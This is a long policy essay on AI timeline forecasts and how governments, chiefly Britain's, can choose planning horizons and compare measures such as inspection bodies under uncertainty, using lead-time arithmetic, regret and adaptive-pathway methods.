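During 2025 many forecasters pushed their dates back. After GPT-5's release, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its odds of fully automated AI research before 2028, because that would probably require a breakthrough that broke the existing trend. Lifland's median forecast for AI as good as top experts moved from 2031 in April to 2035 in November.

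AGI timelines then reversed direction. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) traces the change to Claude Opus 4.5, which persuaded many programmers that they could leave substantial projects to an agent. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" and said they would take another decade to work, but two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind.

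By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for when AI could take over a company's coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By the time he recorded his review in July, Wiblin had brought his own estimate for AGI forward by about a year.

The largest jump came in November. In August, Kokotajlo had given an even chance that AI would replace human AI researchers before 2029. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, he also gave a 23% chance that AI would match top experts by the end of 2027. In November, the authors' estimates for that second event ranged from 35% to 65%. They say METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change.

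Lifland and colleagues infer from that report that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, an outcome to which they had given less than a 4% chance even in their most aggressive forecast in August. They had also taken some comfort in August from getting similar answers from three ways of estimating the date, based on time horizons, coding speed and revenue. That agreement was a poor guide to how wrong all three could be. They had chosen the inputs themselves and acknowledged that they might have leaned towards their existing views.

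The same caution applies to the new dates. Most of the methods behind them use Anthropic's figures or METR's estimate of the company's speed-up, so an error there would affect several of the dates at once. The authors published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusions.

Other people who take short timelines seriously have shifted their forecasts less, or further. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI replaces human AI researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months. Someone planning for ten years can't rebuild the plan after each of these updates. A planner can test a range of dates by checking whether the version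 from a year ago would have included today's medians. A range of 2030 to 2040, which looked cautious in November 2025, would have failed this test.

### How accurate forecasters have been

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred.

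The biggest misses were in mathematics and coding. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On a coding benchmark, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, again above average, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

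In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to validate the proof.

Forecasters also underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027* projected that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that events overall had moved at 70–90% of the speed in its scenario. It also judged that the scenario's prediction that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026 seemed to have failed.

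AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which follows the loudest public predictions, gives the opposite impression. Of the five predictions it had settled by September, only one came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Hinton's prediction about radiologists and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen this way can't measure anyone's general accuracy. Todd's sample is also slanted, because he had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well come by 2030 and was partly grading his own work. He does report that company leaders were too optimistic, and estimates that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

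Separating predictions about test scores from predictions about society makes the two records easier to reconcile. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The recent errors are therefore a good reason to give more weight to models that predict fast progress in what AI can do in a laboratory, but they are much weaker evidence about how quickly hospitals or law firms will change.

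Nobody can score the long-range forecasts yet. The median date in the first AI Impacts survey was 2061, which is still 35 years away. But a planner can check whether the forecasts drift. The median moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2059, 2047 and then 2042, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years. If respondents in each round had made full use of the evidence, the next median would have been as likely to move later as earlier. Three moves in one direction are too few to prove a bias, but they are a reason to doubt that the median will stay at 2042.

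### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to much of this arithmetic. They argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe rest on neither past cases nor a precise model. The same objection applies to dates for transformative AI, which has also never arrived before. Such numbers express personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider a sound basis for policy.

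The usual reply is that a planner can't avoid acting on odds. Ord gives the example of a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't erupt because experts consider that credible too. The mayor is implicitly betting against an eruption. Suppose a measure costs £10 million and would prevent £200 million of damage if transformative AI arrived within five years, but would otherwise be useless. It pays for itself on average if the chance of arrival in that time is above 5%. A government that looks only at average costs and rejects the measure is acting as if the chance were below 5%.

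The reply shows that refusing to give a number isn't neutral, but it doesn't make anyone's judgement more reliable or show that the government has a precise number in mind. The government's decision reveals only whether it puts the probability above or below 5%, and even that depends on a disputed estimate of the damage. The objection is also weaker for dates than for catastrophe, because forecasts of benchmarks and revenue can be checked every few months, as Todd's comparison shows. However, success on those questions may not carry over to forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive.

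The objection still limits how a planner should use the pooled figures. The 30% in the example combines two assumptions and a choice of weights, so approval of a measure should not depend on whether the figure is 30% or 25%. A range of 15% to 45% shows the uncertainty and is enough to decide on the £10 million measure, which pays for itself throughout the range.

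## Choosing how far ahead to look

A planner who has accepted a range of dates still has to decide how much of it to consider for each decision. A company that can shut down a faulty AI agent within an hour may need to think only about the next few weeks, while a government that wants a treaty on inspecting AI developers has to think about the 2030s. A planner can set the horizon for each decision by estimating how long the measure takes to work, how likely transformative AI is to arrive before it does, and how long the risk assessment behind it stays valid.

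### Adding up the lead time

A measure's lead time starts with the decision to adopt it, but AI keeps improving while a government notices a problem and debates the response. The full lead time runs from the first sign of trouble and includes noticing the problem, deciding on a response, building the measure and waiting for it to take effect. The analysis has to look at least that far ahead because the measure can't help any sooner. It has to look further if the measure needs several years of use to repay its cost.

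A government might take 6 months to recognise that AI developers need inspecting, 12 to pass a law, 18 to recruit inspectors and 12 to finish the first inspections, a total of 48 months. These figures are invented, but real delays can easily be as long. METR's report of November 2026 described a speed-up at Anthropic that had begun about a year earlier. Later that month the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that he wanted the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027 (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Even if nothing goes wrong, the decision alone would take a year.

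If an AI capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) during a lead time of L months. The table uses two of the doubling times that researchers have estimated for METR's time horizons.

| Full lead time | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 24 months | 64-fold | 11-fold |
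| 48 months | about 4,100-fold | about 116-fold |

From a starting time horizon of 16 hours, 116-fold growth would let AI handle tasks that take just under one working year. Growth of 4,100-fold would extend that to about 33 working years, a length that is hardly meaningful and that METR could not test. The trend may well break before then. If the faster growth stopped after two years, the factor would be 64 however long the lead time was. The danger from AI also doesn't increase in proportion to its time horizon.

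The calculation still helps in designing the measure. A law that lists the dangerous tasks of 2026 would probably be out of date by the first inspection, so inspectors need the power to change their tests. The calculation also shows that cutting a year from the lead time reduces the growth the measure must cope with by a factor of 8 at the faster rate and 3.3 at the slower one. Noticing problems sooner can save some of that time. Britain's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for example, would require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

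### How long an assessment stays valid

A risk assessment describes the models that existed when someone tested them. Suppose the assessors conclude that a model would have to be four times as capable before it could do serious harm. That fourfold gap is their safety margin, and it shrinks as new models appear. If capability doubles every d months, a margin of m runs out after t months, when 2^(t/d) = m. Solving for t gives

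period of validity = doubling time × log2(safety margin)

The logarithm is the number of doublings that fit into the margin. Two doublings use up a fourfold margin.

| Safety margin | Valid for, at a 4-month doubling time | Valid for, at a 7-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4 months | 7 months |
| 4-fold | 8 months | 14 months |
| 10-fold | 13 months | 23 months |
| 100-fold | 27 months | 47 months |

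Even a hundredfold margin runs out before a measure with a 48-month lead time takes effect. An inspection body that takes this long to set up therefore can't rely on the assessment that persuaded the government to create it.

The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant, but in cybersecurity it hasn't. When AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks from eight months to 4.7, the time a fourfold margin would last fell from 16 months to about nine. To be safe, an assessor should use the shortest plausible doubling time.

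The formula also assumes smooth growth, but capability reaches the public in jumps, and a single release can use up several months of margin in a day. It ignores changes in anything other than capability, too. A model that was safe behind its developer's filters may become dangerous without improving if someone steals it or gives it access to the internet. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports evidence to MPs that some models can't be reliably recalled once they have been widely copied.

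Measuring the margin is the hardest part. When a model solves the longest tasks in a test, as Claude Mythos Preview did in AISI's, the result shows only a minimum for its capability, so the true margin may be smaller than it appears. If Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, as METR thought plausible, there was no margin left (a factor of 1, whose logarithm is zero), so a claim that the models were below the threshold would have been out of date when Anthropic published it.

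A margin also has to be measured from an agreed limit, and until ministers set one, nobody can calculate when a government's assessment expires. The Commons committee listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of risk thresholds and definitions of unacceptable harm. The Society for Computers & Law notes that companies apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them.

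Finally, the period of validity starts with the test, not publication. At the faster rate, a fourfold margin lasts eight months, and a review as long as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic would use up almost a third of that.

### The chance that AI arrives first

A slow project may finish too late to be of any use. If it is worthless once transformative AI has arrived, then

expected value = benefit × (1 − chance that AI arrives before the project pays off)

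Ord sees a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a five-year project keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He once hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on the largest risks to humanity, because he thought AGI might be too close, but there was enough time for the book to have an effect. In his essay for Forethought, he guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

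Kokotajlo's forecast of early 2026 leads to a heavier discount. It gave a 10% chance within one year, and a 50% chance within four, that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A one-year project then keeps 90% of its value and a four-year project keeps 50%, so for the same cost the four-year project needs 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 times the benefit to be equally worthwhile. The AI Futures estimates of November make the discount heavier still, with a project due to produce its benefits at the end of 2027 keeping only 35% to 65% of its value.

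The inspection body with a 48-month lead time would keep half its value under Kokotajlo's earlier forecast and 80% to 90% under Ord's. Part of that gap comes from their definitions, because the two men forecast different events. But neither figure is low enough to rule out slow projects in general. Ord told Wiblin in an interview that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, and that this would hardly matter if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternative. His example is Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate to charity. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and he thinks this has done thousands of times as much good as his giving alone would have. Such multiples are easier to find in hindsight, when people have forgotten the organisations that failed.

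The formula treats the arrival of AI as a deadline, which suits some measures better than others. If half of a project's benefit would survive the arrival, then on Kokotajlo's figures the four-year project needs only about 1.3 times the benefit of the one-year project. Gradual social harms may have no deadline. AI already makes cyberattacks easier, so each month of delay in a measure against them means a month less protection. Planners should therefore use the date of each hazard rather than a single date for transformative AI.

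The formula can also overrate slow projects, because a measure that works after one year may provide three years of protection before one that takes four years starts to work. Ord adds that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, so an hour of it today may achieve more. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing late.

### How far official assessments look

The British government chooses how far ahead to assess risks mainly by how quickly threats change, not by how long a response takes. Its National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026), officials estimate the chance of malicious events such as cyberattacks over two years and of other events over five, because malicious threats can change much more quickly.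 Two years is a sensible window for deciding how many emergency teams to keep ready, but it is too short for judging a measure that takes four years to start working, because the estimate ends two years before then.

Most of the UK government's long-term thinking about AI happens outside the Register's scoring system. Officials divide risks into acute ones, sudden events that need an emergency response, and chronic ones, which do damage over many years. They class AI as chronic, along with climate change and antibiotic resistance. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 such risks and recommends workshops where participants imagine consequences from one to more than 20 years ahead. In one sample scenario, criminals use AI to design better ransomware when companies can't find enough skilled people to defend them.

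Twenty years is long enough for almost any measure, but the analysis gives no probability scores, on the grounds that they work poorly for systemic, lasting risks. This makes it hard for a minister to rank AI against a flood or a pandemic. The division between acute and chronic risks also doesn't fit some AI risks. A sudden loss of control would be acute because it would need an emergency response, even if it followed years of gradual progress. Officials responsible for an acute risk must show how chronic risks make it worse, which helps with AI-assisted cyberattacks but less with a disaster that has no entry of its own.

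An MP raised this gap by asking whether the next Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, replied in February that the government kept all risks under review and had already included AI as a chronic risk (Cabinet Office, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An Australian commentary, The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps*, puts the chance of losing control of an AI system within five years at 10–20%. That would fall in the second-highest likelihood band on the British scale, alongside a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen. The Australian figure is a contestable judgement, but critics could at least challenge a published score.

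Other organisations use similar periods. In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that over the next two years a divide would grow between organisations that can keep up with AI-enabled threats and those that can't. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) looks five years ahead. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also looked five years ahead when they rated 24 AI risks over three rounds of questions. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) has separate chapters on the world in 2026, 2028 and 2036.

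| Who is looking ahead | At what | How far | Far enough for a 48-month lead time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government | Malicious acute risks | 2 years | No |
| UK government | Other acute risks | 5 years | Yes, with one year to spare |
| UK government | Chronic risks, including AI | 1 to over 20 years | Yes, but without probabilities |
| UK government | Acute threats to health | 5 years | Yes, with one year to spare |
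| National Cyber Security Centre | AI-enabled cyber threats | 2 years | No |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Harms from AI | 5 years | Yes, with one year to spare |
| World Economic Forum | Global risks of all kinds | Up to 10 years | Yes |

AI developers often make safety decisions about models they have already trained, which leaves very little time. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only 27 days after first warning that it might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. A developer can add safeguards to its own product within weeks, so a short horizon may be enough for its release decisions. Power companies and hospitals that have to withstand attacks by such a model need much longer to prepare, and the developer's announcement gives them too little notice.

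How often officials update an assessment matters as much as how far ahead it looks. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025*, published in January 2025, announced that officials would reassess risks more regularly, instead of all at once. Still, the *National Risk Register 2026* came out 18 months later, in July 2026. To remain valid for 18 months, a judgement about AI would need a margin of about 6-fold at a seven-month doubling time, and about 23-fold at four months. The government plans to replace its *Chronic Risks Analysis* before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until 2029.

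### What Parliament's critics say

Covid-19 showed that planners can look far enough ahead and still prepare for the wrong thing, a mistake that a longer planning horizon would not have corrected. Lord Arbuthnot told the House of Lords (2023) that officials had placed a pandemic in the top tier of risks but had expected influenza. They had advised that a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths. By the time he spoke, Covid-19 had killed some 211,000 people in Britain.

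He was introducing a Lords report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, which called for the government to rely less on forecasting separate risks and to build general preparedness, according to PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks*. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, similarly recommended that officials assess how vulnerable the country is to each acute risk as well as how likely the risk is. The assessment would cover existing defences, crisis plans and how quickly the danger could develop. Speed matters for the planning horizon because a fast danger leaves no time to start building defences after the first sign.

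The government has accepted some of this. Its guide to the 2026 Register describes preparing for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services. But in November 2026 another Lords committee still found British planning out of date, underfunded and untested. The National's *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'* (2026) reports that the committee wants a coherent strategy within six months and more openness about possible chains of emergencies, including ones that start with the malicious use of AI. *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report* (Raj, 2026) explains that plans still tend to treat emergencies one at a time. The committee also wants more long-term prevention and compulsory exercises to test the plans.

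Both the government and its critics have paid more attention to AI over these years. It first appeared in the Register in 2023, when the Labour MP Darren Jones complained that the government had "barely mentioned" it, according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023). City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reports that by December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians were campaigning for tighter regulation and warning that superintelligent AI could be the most dangerous technology since nuclear weapons.

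Ministers have also been criticised for looking too far ahead. In February 2024 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee thought the government had become too preoccupied with a narrow idea of AI safety. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the committee considered fears for human survival exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, warned against missing opportunities out of caution about "far-off and improbable risks" (ITPro, *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*).

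The committee was right to stress cyberattacks. In November 2026 Burnham told MPs that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. He also read out a letter from AISI, which believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. That more distant risk had come much closer in under three years. A measure with a 48-month lead time would not take effect until February 2028 even if the government had begun it when the committee reported.

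The letter doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely, but the committee never ruled one out, asked for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models, and noted that there were no early-warning indicators for a rapid spread of dangerous capabilities. That lack of warning is a reason to start early on preparations that take a long time, and not to dismiss the risk as a distraction.

### Whether to prepare before a risk is immediate

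Narayanan and Kapoor give a more careful argument for a limited horizon. They write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial society would be like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They therefore describe a world in which AI is much more advanced than it is today but still a normal technology, and see no need to look past it. They expect to be better able to anticipate what comes next once that world exists.

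The AI Futures Project replies that a crisis 25, 50 or even 200 years away can still deserve attention now. It points to problems that people wish earlier generations had tackled, such as climate change, the US federal debt, antibiotic-resistant bacteria and housing shortages in large cities. It adds that rebuilding the nuclear power industry could take decades, so a country that wants the benefits now should have started long ago. The group accepts that distant risks are harder to foresee and prevent, and that planners should therefore discount the benefits of acting early, but it argues that some basic steps against a sufficiently terrible risk are still worth taking.

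The examples are persuasive about delay, but they were chosen with hindsight, and a fair list would also include preparations for dangers that never came. In each of the four cases, a useful remedy was also available decades earlier, such as building more houses or prescribing fewer antibiotics. Nobody can be confident that today's ideas for controlling AI would help with systems built in 2080. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about electricity applies well to detailed plans for such systems, but less well to simple preparations such as training more experts or giving a regulator the right to inspect.

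The two sides could settle much of this by comparing the warning time, from the first clear sign of a danger to the harm itself, with the full time a response takes once someone has noticed the sign. If the warning time is longer, a planner can safely wait. Narayanan and Kapoor think waiting makes sense because they expect AI to change society gradually, with decades of warning. They reject a "fast takeoff", and their case for a limited horizon depends on being right about that. The AI Futures Project expects recursive self-improvement to shorten the warning time to a few years or less.

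Waiting does save money. Suppose again that a measure costs £10 million and would prevent £200 million of damage, but that the harm is 50 years away and the measure takes four years to build. For a government that discounts future costs by 3% a year, starting in 46 years would cost the equivalent of £2.6 million today, a saving of about £7.4 million. But if the harm comes early and with less than four years' warning, the government that waited suffers £200 million of damage it could have prevented. A chance of about 4% that this will happen is enough to cancel the saving. This estimate is rough because it doesn't discount the damage and assumes that a measure built now would still work in 50 years. The chance would have to be higher to justify building a less effective or more expensive measure now.

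This reasoning gives only limited support to slow measures on the short-timelines view. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2027, a measure with a 48-month lead time would come too late even if the government started it today. The main reason to start it now is that transformative AI might arrive later, for example in the 2030s, when a measure started today would be working but one started later would not be ready. Ord and the Metaculus forecasters both put their medians in that decade. Someone who was certain of 2027 should choose measures that work within months.

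### Looking too far or not far enough

Planners who look too far ahead may prepare for a world that never exists. Ord points out in his Forethought essay that if transformative AI came in 2028, the American president and the leading AI companies would probably be the same as now. By 2035, a financial crash might have removed today's leading companies, China might be making its own advanced chips or have invaded Taiwan, and high unemployment might have changed what voters want from AI regulation. Large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote. He concludes that plans for later dates should depend less on today's details, and that people should stay open to ideas that would be politically impossible now.

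Warnings about distant dangers can also damage the credibility of the people who give them. Ord worries that if many years pass without a transformation, the public will decide that those who warned about AI were wrong, even if they had only said it was possible. They might then have little influence when it mattered. Money and attention are also limited, and a government that devotes both to risks in the 2040s may neglect the hospitals and small companies that criminals are attacking now.

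The harm from looking too few years ahead is harder to see, because the analysis leaves out the measures that would have helped. If a government evaluates everything over two years, a regulator that takes four years to set up will look like pure expense. Each two-year review can reach the same conclusion, until the government has no regulator and no time left to create one.

A government can give different teams different horizons. The team that repairs software flaws can plan for the next few months, while another drafts a treaty that may take ten years. Ord told Wiblin that individuals don't each need to prepare for every possible date, as long as somebody is working on each plausible period. He thinks the mistake is for everyone to act as if the same date were certain.

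## Comparing measures when the odds cannot be agreed

Even if a government gives its teams different horizons, it still has to decide how much money each team gets. Suppose two ministers are considering the same list of measures. One puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 15% and the other at 45%, the two ends of the range in the pooling example, and neither can persuade the other. Decision theorists have developed several ways to compare measures when people disagree like this, and some need no probabilities.

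### Three measures and two futures

Imagine that the ministers can afford one of three measures:

- emergency measures, such as a crisis team with plans for shutting down dangerous AI systems, which take effect within months but achieve little in the long run;
- institution-building, such as a full inspection body, which takes years and does the most good if AI arrives late;
- expandable measures, such as a small inspection team with the legal powers and reserve budget to grow quickly.

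The payoffs below are invented. "Early" means within five years, and a measure's regret is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in the same future.

| Measure | Payoff if AI arrives early | Payoff if AI arrives late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures | 8 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Institution-building | 1 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
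| Expandable measures | 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The usual method is to choose the highest expected value, which is the average payoff weighted by the probabilities. If p is the chance of early arrival,

emergency measures = 8p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 6p

institution-building = p + 9(1 − p) = 9 − 8p

expandable measures = 6p + 6(1 − p) = 6

Institution-building comes out best when p is below 37.5%, expandable measures between 37.5% and 66.7%, and emergency measures above that. The minister who says 15% therefore prefers institution-building (7.8 against 6), and the one who says 45% prefers expandable measures (6 against 5.4). The calculation narrows their dispute without settling it, since they now need to agree only on whether the chance is above or below 37.5%.

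They could also ignore the odds and compare the worst result of each measure. Emergency measures score at least 2, institution-building at least 1 and expandable measures at least 6, so they would choose expandable measures. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), on the economics of climate change, describes such decisions as often too conservative. For example, a minister following this rule would reject a measure that scored 5 if AI arrived early and 20 if it arrived late, to gain one point in the early case.

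Under the minimax regret rule, which is less cautious, a planner picks the measure whose largest possible regret is smallest. Expandable measures come out best again, with a largest regret of 3, compared with 7 for each of the other two. Climate researchers also use this rule. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) ranks climate policies by their largest regret across 100 model structures from published work, and, as the title indicates, the more robust policies cut emissions faster.

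Awkwardly, adding an option nobody chooses can change the rule's result. Suppose an official suggests a crash programme that would score 14 if AI arrived early and 0 if it arrived late. The best possible payoff in the early case is now 14, so the largest regret for expandable measures rises to 8. The largest regret for emergency measures stays at 7, and the crash programme's is 9. The ministers would therefore reject the programme but switch from expandable to emergency measures because it had been suggested.

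The result also depends on what the planner counts as a separate future. The climate researchers averaged over the uncertain numbers within each model and kept only the models separate. The ministers could do the same with the fast and slow models from the pooling example, which give 55% and 5% chances of arrival within five years.

| Measure | Expected payoff under the fast model | Expected payoff under the slow model | Largest regret |
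|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures | 5.3 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| Institution-building | 4.6 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Expandable measures | 6 | 6 | 2.6 |

If the models are treated as the possible futures, institution-building has the smallest maximum regret, because even the fast model leaves a 45% chance that AI arrives late. Two people can therefore apply the same rule to the same payoffs and disagree because they define the futures differently. Using the models seems more sensible here, since hardly anyone in the dispute claims that early arrival is certain, but it reintroduces probabilities that are no better founded than before.

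### Ord's warning about regret

Ord thinks people already worry too much about regret. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he imagines finishing the manuscript of a new book after three and a half years, only for transformative AI to arrive while the publisher is still typesetting it. He would feel terrible, and he suspects that fear of this feeling puts people off long projects that have higher expected value. He says no textbook on rationality tells people to decide by asking whether they might feel like a "chump".

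In the payoff table, institution-building has an expected value of 7.4 at Ord's odds of one in five for early arrival, and expandable measures still have 6. A planner who accepts those odds but picks expandable measures to limit possible regret gives up 1.4 points on average, nearly a fifth of the expected value of institution-building.

Textbooks recommend minimax regret in some circumstances, but it isn't quite what Ord describes. The author who fears a wasted manuscript considers only the possibility that AI arrives early. The formal rule gives equal weight to the opposite mistake, where the author gives up the book but AI doesn't arrive until 2045, so the book would have had many years to influence people. In the table, emergency measures carry as much regret as institution-building.

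Ord's warning is stronger for a person who has odds and declines to use them than for two ministers who have no shared odds. But both ministers think the chance of early arrival is between 15% and 45%, and emergency measures don't have the highest expected value anywhere in that range, so they can drop that option without deciding which of them is right.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Two futures are enough to explain the rules, but a real decision has to consider many more. AI might arrive in any of dozens of years, under different governments, and with stronger or weaker defences. Robust decision making, a method that Lempert and colleagues described in 2003, uses computers to handle this variety. They wanted planners to ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests, instead of what the long-term future will bring, and they used sustainable development as their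 test case.

An analyst starts with a proposed strategy and a model of how its results depend on circumstances. A computer tests the strategy under thousands of combinations of assumptions, and the analyst looks for those in which it does much worse than the alternatives. Someone then revises the strategy to handle those cases, and the process repeats. People who disagree about the future can take part without changing their views, as long as the combinations include the assumptions each of them believes.

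An analyst assessing an inspection body with a 48-month lead time might vary the year in which AI arrives, how fast its capabilities grow and how many developers there are. The analyst could find that the body fails when AI arrives within four years, or when capabilities grow too fast for its staff to keep their tests up to date. Ministers could then discuss whether a small emergency team is worth funding to cover those cases, which is easier than discussing the right median date.

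However, the method needs a model of AI's effects on society that both sides trust, and nobody has one. It also replaces the argument about probabilities with one about which futures are plausible. If a minister leaves out arrival before 2030, slow measures will look very robust because they haven't been tested against early arrival.

Some researchers still think AI policy would benefit from the method. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) warns that without it, planners tend either to disagree about their assumptions and do nothing, or to commit to one forecast and be unprepared when events differ. The paper argues that AI companies' safety policies are good at controlling a single company's decisions to release its models but poorly suited to a crisis that affects many organisations, because they lack shared signals and responses agreed in advance.

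A strategy can also include its own adjustments. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a climate policy with a safety valve, which ensures that emissions fall but keeps the cost from rising too high. Similarly, a government that requires AI inspections could let a developer release its model if the inspectors miss a fixed deadline. This would limit the losses from delay if AI turned out to be less dangerous than ministers had feared. The rule would need an exception for cases where the inspectors were late because they had found something alarming.

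### Planning a route instead of a date

Choices made now can also limit what a government can do later. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* treats this as a form of deep uncertainty in its own right, because planners can't judge a series of connected decisions one by one. Adaptive pathways, which Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues introduced in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), are a response to this problem. A planner sets out a long-term vision, commits to some short-term actions and prepares a framework for choosing later ones.

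The method starts from the fact that every action eventually stops being enough. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, call this moment an adaptation tipping point. A dyke that protects a town against half a metre of sea-level rise reaches its tipping point when the sea has risen that far, whether that happens in 2050 or 2090. The planner needs to know what the dyke can withstand and what could replace it, but doesn't need to know the year. Planners can draw the different sequences of actions like the lines of a metro map, with places to change from one line to another.

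Tipping points are useful when people disagree about dates. An inspection team that can examine four new models a year reaches its tipping point when developers release five. Two ministers can agree on that even if they disagree about whether transformative AI will arrive by 2030. They can pass a law now that allows the team to expand, and hire the extra staff later. They would still need to decide which observations should trigger the expansion.

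The planner still needs some idea of how fast AI is improving, because the next action has to be ready before the tipping point. If the action takes 12 months to prepare and AI capability doubles every four months, the signal to begin has to come when AI reaches an eighth of the capability the existing measure can handle. If capability doubles every seven months, the signal could come at about 30% of that level. A sudden jump in capability could pass both the signal and the tipping point at once.

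| Method | What the planner has to supply | What the planner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Futures, payoffs and probabilities | The measure with the best average result |
| Worst case | Futures and payoffs | The measure with the least bad worst result |
| Minimax regret | Futures, payoffs and a full list of alternatives | The measure that can never turn out very much worse than the best alternative |
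| Robust decision making | A model, ranges for its uncertain inputs and a standard for acceptable results | A strategy that does acceptably well in most futures, and a description of those in which it fails |
| Adaptive pathways | Objectives, possible actions, the limits of each action and its lead time | First steps, later options and signals for changing course |

### Resilience

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the payoffs in an expected-value calculation are as uncertain as the probabilities, and that sometimes it is unclear even whether a policy helps or harms. Nobody can reliably measure the benefits that people lose when a government restricts access to AI. People also value outcomes differently. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live will treat human extinction as an enormous loss, and others may not accept that valuation.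 These problems also affect the worst-case and regret rules, which depend on payoffs too.

They want governments to prefer policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them were wrong. They add a political test, which is that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. The strategy they recommend is resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. It covers several kinds of policy:

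- protecting institutions that AI could weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the ability to respond, for example through research, technical expertise in government and transparency rules for developers;
- preparing directly for harm, with early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers;
- spreading AI and control over it more widely, through competition, openly published models and several regulators instead of one.

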